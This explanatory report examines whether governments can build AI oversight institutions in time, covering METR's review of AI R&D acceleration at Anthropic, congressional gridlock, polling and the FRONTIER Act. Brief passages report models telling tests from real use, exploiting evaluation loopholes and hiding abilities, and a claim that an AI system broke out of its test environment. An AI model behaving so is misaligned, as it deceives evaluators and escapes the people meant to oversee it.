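# Can governments and international bodies build institutions for AI fast enough?

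## What "fast enough" means

AI governance means deciding who may build and use artificial intelligence, on what terms, and who checks that they comply. So far, companies have done much of this themselves. Governments and international bodies want a larger role, but both tend to move slowly because parties in a legislature disagree and rival states distrust one another. Meanwhile, the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep releasing stronger ones.

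This report asks whether governments and international bodies can have working institutions in place before they are needed. Shouqing Zhu, an adviser at the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, asks much the same question in Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?* and takes some hope from history, noting that industrialisation transformed labour regulation and global finance gave rise to international banking standards. These examples show that institutions came eventually, but whether they came fast enough depends on how late they were and how much harm came first.

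An institution is a lasting body or set of rules with a mandate, staff or procedures. People often confuse it with lesser things, so it helps to distinguish four categories. A *statement* is a text that states or companies agree on without taking on a legal duty. One example is the recommendation on the ethics of AI that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted unanimously in November 2021. A *forum* is a place where the parties keep meeting, like the G20 or the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance, which includes companies, governments and academics. A *rule* creates a duty and a penalty for breaking it, as the European Union's AI Act does. A *body with staff and powers* can inspect, test or verify, and the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Writing in Just Security while the AI Act was still a draft, the legal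 scholar Simon Chesterman proposed a similar agency for AI. States would share the technology's benefits widely and promise in return not to turn it into a weapon.

Counting statements makes progress look faster than it is, because a statement can take a weekend while an institution can take years to build. Chesterman complained that principles were multiplying while companies cut or sidelined their safety teams. More recently, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment first commissioned by governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It adds that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

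### Why law falls behind

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and agencies meant to govern it. Chesterman attributes it to technology's ability to change exponentially while legal, social and economic systems change in increments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about what would follow if AI sped up research in general, offers a more useful way to see it. It argues that if everything accelerated together, the same events would happen sooner. But people do not think or learn any faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules, so faster technology has the same effect as slower people. The paper imagines replaying the century from 1925, with all its inventions, while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

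Its real example is from 2020, when the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. People were trying to hurry because of the pandemic. One possible reason for the delay is a rule requiring the agency to give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. The rule is reasonable, since notice gives outsiders time to prepare, and a good deal of institutional slowness is similarly deliberate.

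Governments need to know what to regulate as well as act quickly. Half a century ago, David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but that control has become expensive and slow by the time the harms are plain. This Collingridge dilemma would trouble even a legislature that could pass a law overnight, because it still would not know what to put in the law. AI seems to be moving quickly from the early stage to the late one. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week, and that people had taken them up faster than the personal computer.

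Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions flexible or reversible rather than try to foresee the harms. Lawmakers can do this in several ways. A statute can set a duty, such as testing a model before releasing it, and leave the list of tests to an agency that revises it every year. It can include an expiry date. It can also take an "if-then" form, in which stricter duties begin only when a model crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability, so lawmakers don't have to predict when that will happen.

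This is a good reply to the pacing problem, up to a point. Chesterman notes that flexible law may still come too late to prevent harm. It also needs a staffed body with access to the models to rewrite the list of tests. Adaptive law therefore speeds up later rounds of rule-making, but the first round, in which a government creates that body, takes about as long as before.

### A timing test

"Fast enough" becomes a definite claim once it has dates in it. Three delays stand between a problem and a working institution. The *recognition lag* runs from the day the problem appears until people with the power to act believe in it. The *decision lag* runs from then until they have passed the law or signed the treaty, and it grows with the number of veto points, the stages at which one actor can stop a decision. The *building lag* covers the hiring, the access to models and the first piece of work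 that outsiders can trust. The institution is in time if

recognition lag + decision lag + building lag ≤ time left before the need arrives,

counting both sides from the same day.

Whether a government builds an institution fast enough depends on when the harm arrives as well as on how quickly the government works. Suppose AI models begin to give real help to people who attack power grids, and a country wants an office to test every new model for this before release. Ministers take 12 months to accept that the models can do it, the legislature takes 18 months to pass a law and a budget, and the office takes another 12 months to recruit engineers, get access to the models and develop a credible test. The office is ready to test models after 42 months, which is 18 months early if the first serious attack comes at month 60 and 18 months late if it comes at month 24.

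The sum also shows where time can come from. Suppose the ministers had accepted the danger on the first day. The remaining lags still add up to 30 months, which misses a 24-month deadline by half a year. But if the government also recruits a provisional staff while the bill is in committee, the building lag disappears inside the decision lag, the total falls to 18 months, and the office is ready with six to spare. (The cost is that the legislature may vote the bill down and leave the staff with nothing to do.)

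For AI, recognition may not be the easy one of the three that it appears to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The other obstacle is that companies hold the evidence, and there was a good example of this in the autumn of 2026.

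### What sets the deadline

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It spent about eleven weeks from mid-August 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

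METR had several doubts about this figure, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports most of them. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any other period look faster by comparison. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. METR saw nothing that would stop progress over the next twelve months but said it had no confidence in that finding. METR seems right to have given very little weight to an informal poll in which employees guessed that the newest model made them up to twelve times as productive.

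Hardly anyone outside the company could have worked this out. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The acceleration is also clear only in data that include models Anthropic had not released. Even specialists had guessed low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A parliamentary committee was probably further behind than these specialists.

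Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Several rough methods gave them dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, and they published quickly, warning that the modelling might contain errors.

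Under that forecast, the deadline is the end of 2027, about thirteen months away as of December 2026. The hypothetical testing office, starting from nothing, would open in June 2030, roughly two and a half years late. Even if ministers already believed in the danger, it would open a year and a half late.

At the start of the year, the same group's forecast would have supported the opposite verdict. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January that the group's December 2025 model put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2034. That is not quite the same milestone, but the office would have had years to spare before that date. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and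 Halstead (2026) reported almost no change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But even the most aggressive of their model's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that they inferred from METR's report three months later. A government can hardly plan around an estimate that moves like this, but it can't ignore the estimate either, because the surprises since January have pointed to earlier dates.

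Others think the institutions will be needed later, or doubt that the need has a date at all. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus called the original "AI 2027" scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejected its timeline but shared the worry behind it. Both views predate METR's findings, so they are now weaker evidence against a near date. Bengio and colleagues, also writing before those findings, thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Something like that acceleration appears to have begun at one company at least, but METR's evidence does not show how long it will last.

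The better argument for a gradual deadline is that many harms depend on how widely people use a system, not on when it is invented. Bengio and colleagues found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so there is no single date by which institutions are needed to deal with these harms. Fraud and fake intimate images have been a problem for a long time, and an institution that deals with them is already late but still worth having. An AI that can automate AI research is different, because a few months in one company's data centres might settle a great deal before most of the world noticed.

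Mowshowitz takes a middle position. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when events take longer. If nobody slows down, he would still be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028, about 25 months away. Someone sceptical about 2027 could therefore still conclude that an institution that takes 42 months to build would come too late.

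Some deadlines come before the technology arrives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of two rivals in a race to superintelligence who might promise to share power whoever wins. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but only while neither knows who will win. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign, so an agreement of this kind has to be made before the race looks decided.

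People can also move the deadline. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. A year's pause adds twelve months to the right-hand side of the test. Lifland and colleagues want a pause across the industry first and an international agreement after it. That order, at least, is right, since companies can stop more quickly than states can negotiate. But a pause has its own decision lag, and the companies would have to make the decision while competing with one another.

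AI that compresses years of research into months might not shorten the time needed to build institutions by as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence would not "necessarily" speed this up dramatically. Human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the pace, and replacing the people in charge takes months or years. The paper also describes AI delegates that could see both sides' secrets, strike a bargain and then forget everything except the terms, and AI systems that could verify whether the parties kept it. These would remove real obstacles, but governments would first have to trust them, which would also take time. The evidence seems to support little more than the paper's "not necessarily".

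### The risk of acting too early

Acting too early is also a risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, but acting too soon can entrench measures that do not work.

European law on AI is a mild example. The EU first approached AI through data protection, from a directive in 1995 to the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016. Chesterman explains that this reflected the early worry that AI might misuse personal data or profile people unfairly. That worry is still reasonable, but a legislature that had worked only on that problem would have built very little of use against a model that helps with cyberattacks. Chesterman also thinks that when the largest companies ask for regulation, they are partly hoping for friendly rules that raise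 their competitors' costs. A hurried legislature without its own experts would presumably rely on those companies more.

So some lags are safer to cut than others. To shorten the recognition lag, a government needs little more than inspectors and a right to see the evidence. Recruiting early costs some salaries. But during the decision lag, opponents read the draft and find its mistakes, and a government that skips this review may have to live with what it missed. Mistakes in international agreements last longer, because every party has to agree to the correction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. The paper offers this as a reason to settle norms before the technology arrives, but a badly drafted treaty could last just as long.

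## How party polarisation affects lawmaking

The length of the decision lag depends on how many people can block a law and how much their aims differ. An ordinary federal law in the United States needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators if opponents filibuster (keep the debate going to prevent a vote), and the president's signature. If the president vetoes the bill, it needs two-thirds of both chambers instead. These veto points cause little delay when the people who hold them want roughly the same thing, because a draft that satisfies one will nearly satisfy the others. As polarisation moves the parties apart and they lose their moderates, fewer drafts look better than the current law to everyone who can block them, and eventually there may be none.

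### The gridlock interval

*Pivotal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, models when legislators can change a law. Krehbiel ranks legislators by how much of a policy they want and assumes that each votes for a bill only if it comes closer to their wishes than the current law does. A simple majority depends on the median legislator, but Krehbiel argues that the decisive votes are those needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. He calls the legislators who cast them pivots. If the current law lies between the pivots, a range called the gridlock interval, legislators cannot change it, because a move in either direction would lose the vote of a pivot whose support it needs.

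Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly federal law regulates frontier AI models, where 0 means no restrictions and 100 means every release needs a licence. Current law is at 20. The president wants 10 and will veto anything above 20. If senators are ranked from strictest to most permissive, the median senator wants 70, the 60th wants 50 and the 67th wants 30. The 60th senator will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as current law is, so a bill at 70 survives a filibuster, but the president vetoes it. An override needs the 67th senator, who prefers current law to anything above 40, so the strictest law Congress can enact is 40.

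Now suppose the 60th and 67th senators each become 12 points more permissive, and want 38 and 18. The 67th senator now finds the current law slightly too strict, so no bill to tighten it can survive a veto. The median senator still wants 70, and no seat has changed hands, but the bottom of the gridlock interval has dropped from 30 to 18, which puts the current law inside it. Even if the president fully supported a stricter law, the 60th senator would accept nothing above 56.

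Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) use family leave as an example of gridlock. The median legislator wanted a change that the president would veto. The current law lay between the positions of the median legislator and the veto pivot, the legislator whose vote is needed to override a veto, so it stayed in place. The slides conclude that legislative output depends on the width of the gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that cannot be changed. Krehbiel's model also implies that gridlock is normal even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and that the bills that do pass usually have votes from both parties. Adam Brown, in notes on Krehbiel's book, adds that a new president can expect a short burst of laws, most of them incremental, before the policies that can be changed run out.

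The model gives a little more reason for hope about AI than this suggests. There is often almost no law on a new technology, so the status quo starts near one end of the scale, where it is most likely to lie outside the interval. Progress in AI can push it further out. A rule that counted as 20 when models wrote essays might count as 5 once they can attack power grids, because the same text now covers less of the danger. Then even the senator who wants 18 would vote for a stricter law, up to 31. Progress in AI could therefore end the gridlock by itself, but only by making AI more dangerous first, and the resulting law would still be modest.

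### The Congress elected in November 2026

The new Congress sits from January 2027 under a Republican president. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) gives the Democrats 56 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members, with three House races still open on 24 November. If every Democrat votes for a bill and nobody is absent, its supporters need this many Republicans:

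| Step | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

An override would need 28 House Republicans instead of 31 if Democrats win all three open seats. It is harder in the Senate, where it needs 11 of the 44 Republicans, or a quarter, while 31 is less than a fifth of House Republicans. In the model, the 60th senator is the fourth most willing Republican and the 67th is the eleventh.

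Democrats flipped nine Senate seats, the most since 1958 according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), but they still cannot pass most bills alone because of the filibuster, which some budget bills escape. Donald Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, then on 20 November said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", he told the New York Times, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). He is nearly right. An AI bill that he supports needs four Republican senators to pass, whereas one that he opposes needs eleven, plus about thirty House Republicans, to vote against their own president and override his veto.

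### Counting what passes and what fails

A divided government can still pass major laws. According to Sarah Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) was the first book to test systematically whether divided government reduces lawmaking. Mayhew listed the landmark laws passed between 1946 and 1990, using judgments from the time and later assessments by policy specialists. He then compared periods when one party held Congress and the presidency with periods when the parties shared them, and the difference was insignificant. But most of those years were less polarised than the present, and a count of laws does not show what share of the country's problems those laws addressed.

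Binder measures deadlock as the share of prominent legislative issues on which Congress and the president failed to act. She counts an issue as prominent if the New York Times discussed it in at least four unsigned editorials during a two-year Congress. Between 1947 and 2012, deadlock rose with polarisation and with policy differences between the House and the Senate. It was 34% in 2001–02 and 71% in 2011–12, which tied for the highest rate in the period. The effect of divided government was uncertain (p = 0.07), partly because deadlock reached 60% in 2003–04, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. Binder's explanation is close to Krehbiel's. When the parties are near each other, the median senator can amend a bill to satisfy the 60th senator, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster. When the parties are far apart, the 60th may want more changes than the median senator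 will accept.

An obvious weakness of the measure is that a conservative Congress can "fail" by declining to do what the Times wants. But Binder is generous about what counts as success. She counts a two-year highway bill in 2012 as action, although Congress had traditionally funded highways for six years at a time, and she thinks the 71% figure is probably too low.

James Curry and Frances Lee are more optimistic about Congress. In *Congress as Problem Solver* (2026), they collected 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. Congress passed laws on 152 of them, and the majority acted without significant support from the minority party in only 14% of those cases. More than half the time, the majority began with a partisan bill and then backed down on the contentious parts. Over the past fifty years, the average new law has won 77 votes in the Senate and 78% of the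 House, with little change as the parties polarised.

This finding is compatible with Binder's. The laws that pass have votes from both parties because bills without them mostly die, as Krehbiel's model implies. In Curry and Lee's data, 160 of the 312 priorities produced no law. Their earlier study of 254 priorities, *Non-Party Government*, found that majorities got nothing they wanted on 49% of them, and that this share had grown over time. Controlling both Congress and the presidency helps only modestly. Parties that did so still failed outright on 43% of their priorities, according to the Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government*, which draws on the same research.

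Recent years look worse on the simplest measures. Congress passed only 38 laws in 2025, a record low according to Straight Arrow News' *Congress faces record-low productivity and voter discontent ahead of midterms* (2025). Majorities of the two parties opposed each other on 85.3% of roll-call votes that year, compared with a previous record of 74.6%, according to a Roll Call count reposted in prorevnews' *2025 sets new mark for partisanship on Capitol Hill* (2026). The number of laws exaggerates the decline, because Congress now combines many subjects in very large bills. The number of pages enacted had not fallen by 2018, according to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*. Still, an AI bill that has to be included in one of these large bills depends on the larger bill's timetable.

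Congress can move fast after a shock. Of the 35 important issues in 2001–02, eight came directly from the attacks of 11 September. Binder found that Congress and the president acted on all eight but deadlocked on nearly half of the rest. In 2020, when the parties shared power, Congress approved more than $3 trillion in Covid-19 aid. A disaster therefore cuts the decision lag to almost nothing, but a law that passes only after a disaster is too late if the institution it creates is meant to prevent the first one.

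Waiting for polarisation to fade is also a poor plan. Jacob, Lee and Gratton argue that gridlock and polarisation make each other worse. Barber and McCarty (2018) note that reformers have offered new electoral districts, different primaries and changes to campaign finance as panaceas. Even if these reforms worked, they could hardly change who sits in Congress before the elections of November 2028, and some forecasters now expect AI research to be automated before then.

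### What one party builds, the next can undo

Polarisation also makes policy less likely to last. A president who cannot get a bill through Congress can issue orders alone, as Barack Obama did on climate and immigration and Joe Biden did on student loans. Courts restricted or overturned those orders, and the Miller Center calls such action a poor substitute for lasting legislation. Laws passed on party lines are also at risk of reversal. The Democrats' plans for their first 100 days in 2027 include votes to reverse the Republicans' cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. In a study of climate bills in Congress, Zoel Martin Vilato finds that polarisation reduces the number of bills and that both parties reverse policy when control changes.

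If a new government closes an institution, a later one that wants it back has to spend time building it again. The hypothetical testing office in the timing test took 42 months to set up, and a presidential term lasts 48. If ministers accepted the danger on inauguration day and the office still needed 30 months, it would have 18 months of work before a hostile successor could close it. If ministers took a year to be convinced, it would have six. An experienced engineer might not give up a good salary for such a short job, and a company that disliked the tests could stall until the office closed. The Trump administration has already reversed earlier federal oversight measures on AI, and the US testing body has changed its name since Trump took office.

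Whether to prefer a weaker law with votes from both parties, as is usually advised, or a stronger order from one president depends on when the dangerous period arrives. If it arrives by the end of 2027, an order that lasts until Trump leaves office in January 2029 covers it, and spending two years looking for eleven Republican senators would be a mistake. If it arrives in the 2030s, the order is much less useful because it may not last beyond his term.

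### Is AI a party issue?

So far, Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI much less than their parties disagree about most things in Congress. In a March 2026 Vanderbilt University poll, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Other polls found more support among Democrats, but still a majority among Republicans. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred more government regulation to letting companies regulate themselves, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose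 data centers* (2026).

The most useful evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because it asked mostly the same people the same question twice. Between spring and summer, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though changes that small could be sampling error. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much, so few voters in either party object to regulation as such. The main difference is that 31% of Republicans think the current amount is about right, compared with 12% of Democrats.

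There are some signs that the parties are starting to divide over AI. For several years Republicans were the more worried party. In June 2025 the two were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A year later YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans said so in response to a similar question, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These pollsters worded their questions differently, so the gap may not have grown from 5 points to 25 in four months. But The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar change in views of AI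 companies. The parties viewed them in much the same way in 2024, but two years later Democrats had turned against them and Republicans had come to see them more favourably. Some voters may be taking their opinion from Trump, who opposes slowing AI down.

The parties' voters also want some different things from AI policy. Large majorities of both want to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Victoria Balara, 2026) reports that about 6 in 10 Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans want it to act alone. This split makes it harder to get the 67 senators needed to ratify a treaty. Yet a University of Maryland survey by CISSM found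 that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Perhaps voters associate "coordinating with other countries" with one party, but don't see a ban on these weapons that way.

Each party is also divided internally, Republicans more than Democrats. In the Annenberg survey, the share of Republicans opposed to a new data centre in their area rose from 39% to 54% in four months, while 19% were in favour, even though the Republican president wants to build faster. Among Democrats, 69% were opposed and 10% in favour. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of the people in each party said their own side would handle AI better, and roughly 3 in 10 said neither would.

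Curry and Lee argue that real bargaining often finds something for both parties. They object to Krehbiel's model, which puts every policy on a single line, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. An AI bill could offer both sides something by combining tests for frontier models with protection for children, help for displaced workers and measures on China. Parties can make such deals more easily before they take fixed positions, so AI has a better starting point than most subjects. This is an argument for legislating before the gap between the parties' voters widens.

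But politicians, not voters, are the pivots who decide whether a bill passes. Supporting "more regulation" in a poll does not commit anyone to a particular bill, and public attention helps less than one might hope. Binder found that Congress failed to act on about 43% of the issues that the Times covered most and 54% of those it mentioned once, a difference that could be due to chance. In September, Trump and the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord under which the companies would police themselves. As long as he prefers that accord to a law, a bill's chances depend more on the eleventh Republican senator than on the 58% of Republicans who want the government to do more.

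### Do authoritarian states act faster?

A state where only one person can block decisions might seem to have an advantage over a state where many people can. *The 30-Day problem*, by Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, discusses this worry, starting with a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow writes that China's government could decide on a Monday to add a new model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday, with no parliamentary debate or judicial review.

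That example is only an illustration, and it concerns using AI, which is easier to speed up than controlling it. How fast a government switches on a surveillance system shows little about how fast it could set up an office that can order the system switched off. A ruler can create an agency by decree, which shortens the decision lag, but creating one that can contradict the ruler is harder.

Enow's main reply is that authoritarian states lose the ability to find and correct mistakes. China's Covid-19 tracking apps produced false positives that trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and the failures compounded because people had no effective way to challenge them. Researchers also censor themselves to stay out of trouble. Such a state may lose the time it saves in the decision lag to a longer recognition lag, because an engineer who notices that a model is hiding its abilities has a good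 reason to keep quiet. This is plausible, but one example from a pandemic does not show how long the added delay would be. Democracies also learn late when the evidence sits inside private companies, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

Much of the slowness that Enow attributes to democracy comes from the American political system. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass a law without any opposition votes, though its successor can repeal it just as easily.

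## The US Congress and the states, 2025 to 2026

Congress's biggest vote on AI regulation in 2025 was on whether to stop the states from regulating AI. Republican leaders had added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill that the filibuster could not block. Some Republicans disliked the idea as much as Democrats did, so its backers cut it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted federal broadband grants, according to Lima-Strong's *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, still forced a vote, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

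Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has been the main dispute in American AI policy ever since. The 99 to 1 margin probably overstates how united senators were, since nobody gains much by joining a side that is sure to lose. By November, Republican leaders in the House were considering adding the moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called it "a poison pill", and that attempt failed too. Both times, Congress left the states free to regulate AI but passed no national rules.

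President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one has to rely on lawsuits and funding conditions. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued from the start that the president lacks the authority to do more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

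The order needed no vote, but the administration was slow to carry it out. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the onerous laws. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but an analysis in the National Law Review found that Commerce's list and related work at two other agencies were still unfinished in May. The administration had more success when it pressed individual states. In February the White House told Utah's Republican Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's politicians had been uneasy about the old law for some time,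 so the suits may not have been decisive.

The Utah bill's author, Doug Fiefia, is also a Republican, so party polarisation does not explain a fight like this one. He later unseated a Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call (2026). In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties".

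The draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. Both the freeze on state laws and the new duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also covered research funding, school lessons, fraud and whistleblowers, and would put the federal testing body into law. It is a good example of the bargain across several subjects that Curry and Lee think Congress can still strike.

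Many people objected to what they would have to give up under the draft. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Some in the industry objected to the audits and the demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan also differed from House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the elections. The White House did not make clear whether it supported the draft. That week, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

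The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its drafters split it into 11, each intended for the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this committee approved all 11, but also describes them as divided among several committees. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte described "a frustratingly slow process".

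The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It was introduced on 23 July, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) and the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates it to June, probably by confusing it with the draft. Seven weeks from a draft to a revised bill is quick for Congress.

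### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it adds duties as companies get bigger. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
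| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also retain a licensed verifier |

An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, would assess whether the framework is good enough. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

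The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model would have to be helping someone make a weapon, committing what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and some incidents count even if they hurt nobody. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets the definition as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said an advanced AI system had done so the same week they introduced the bill.

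The Secretary could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. This power is much stronger than anything in the transparency rules, and it covers unreleased models.

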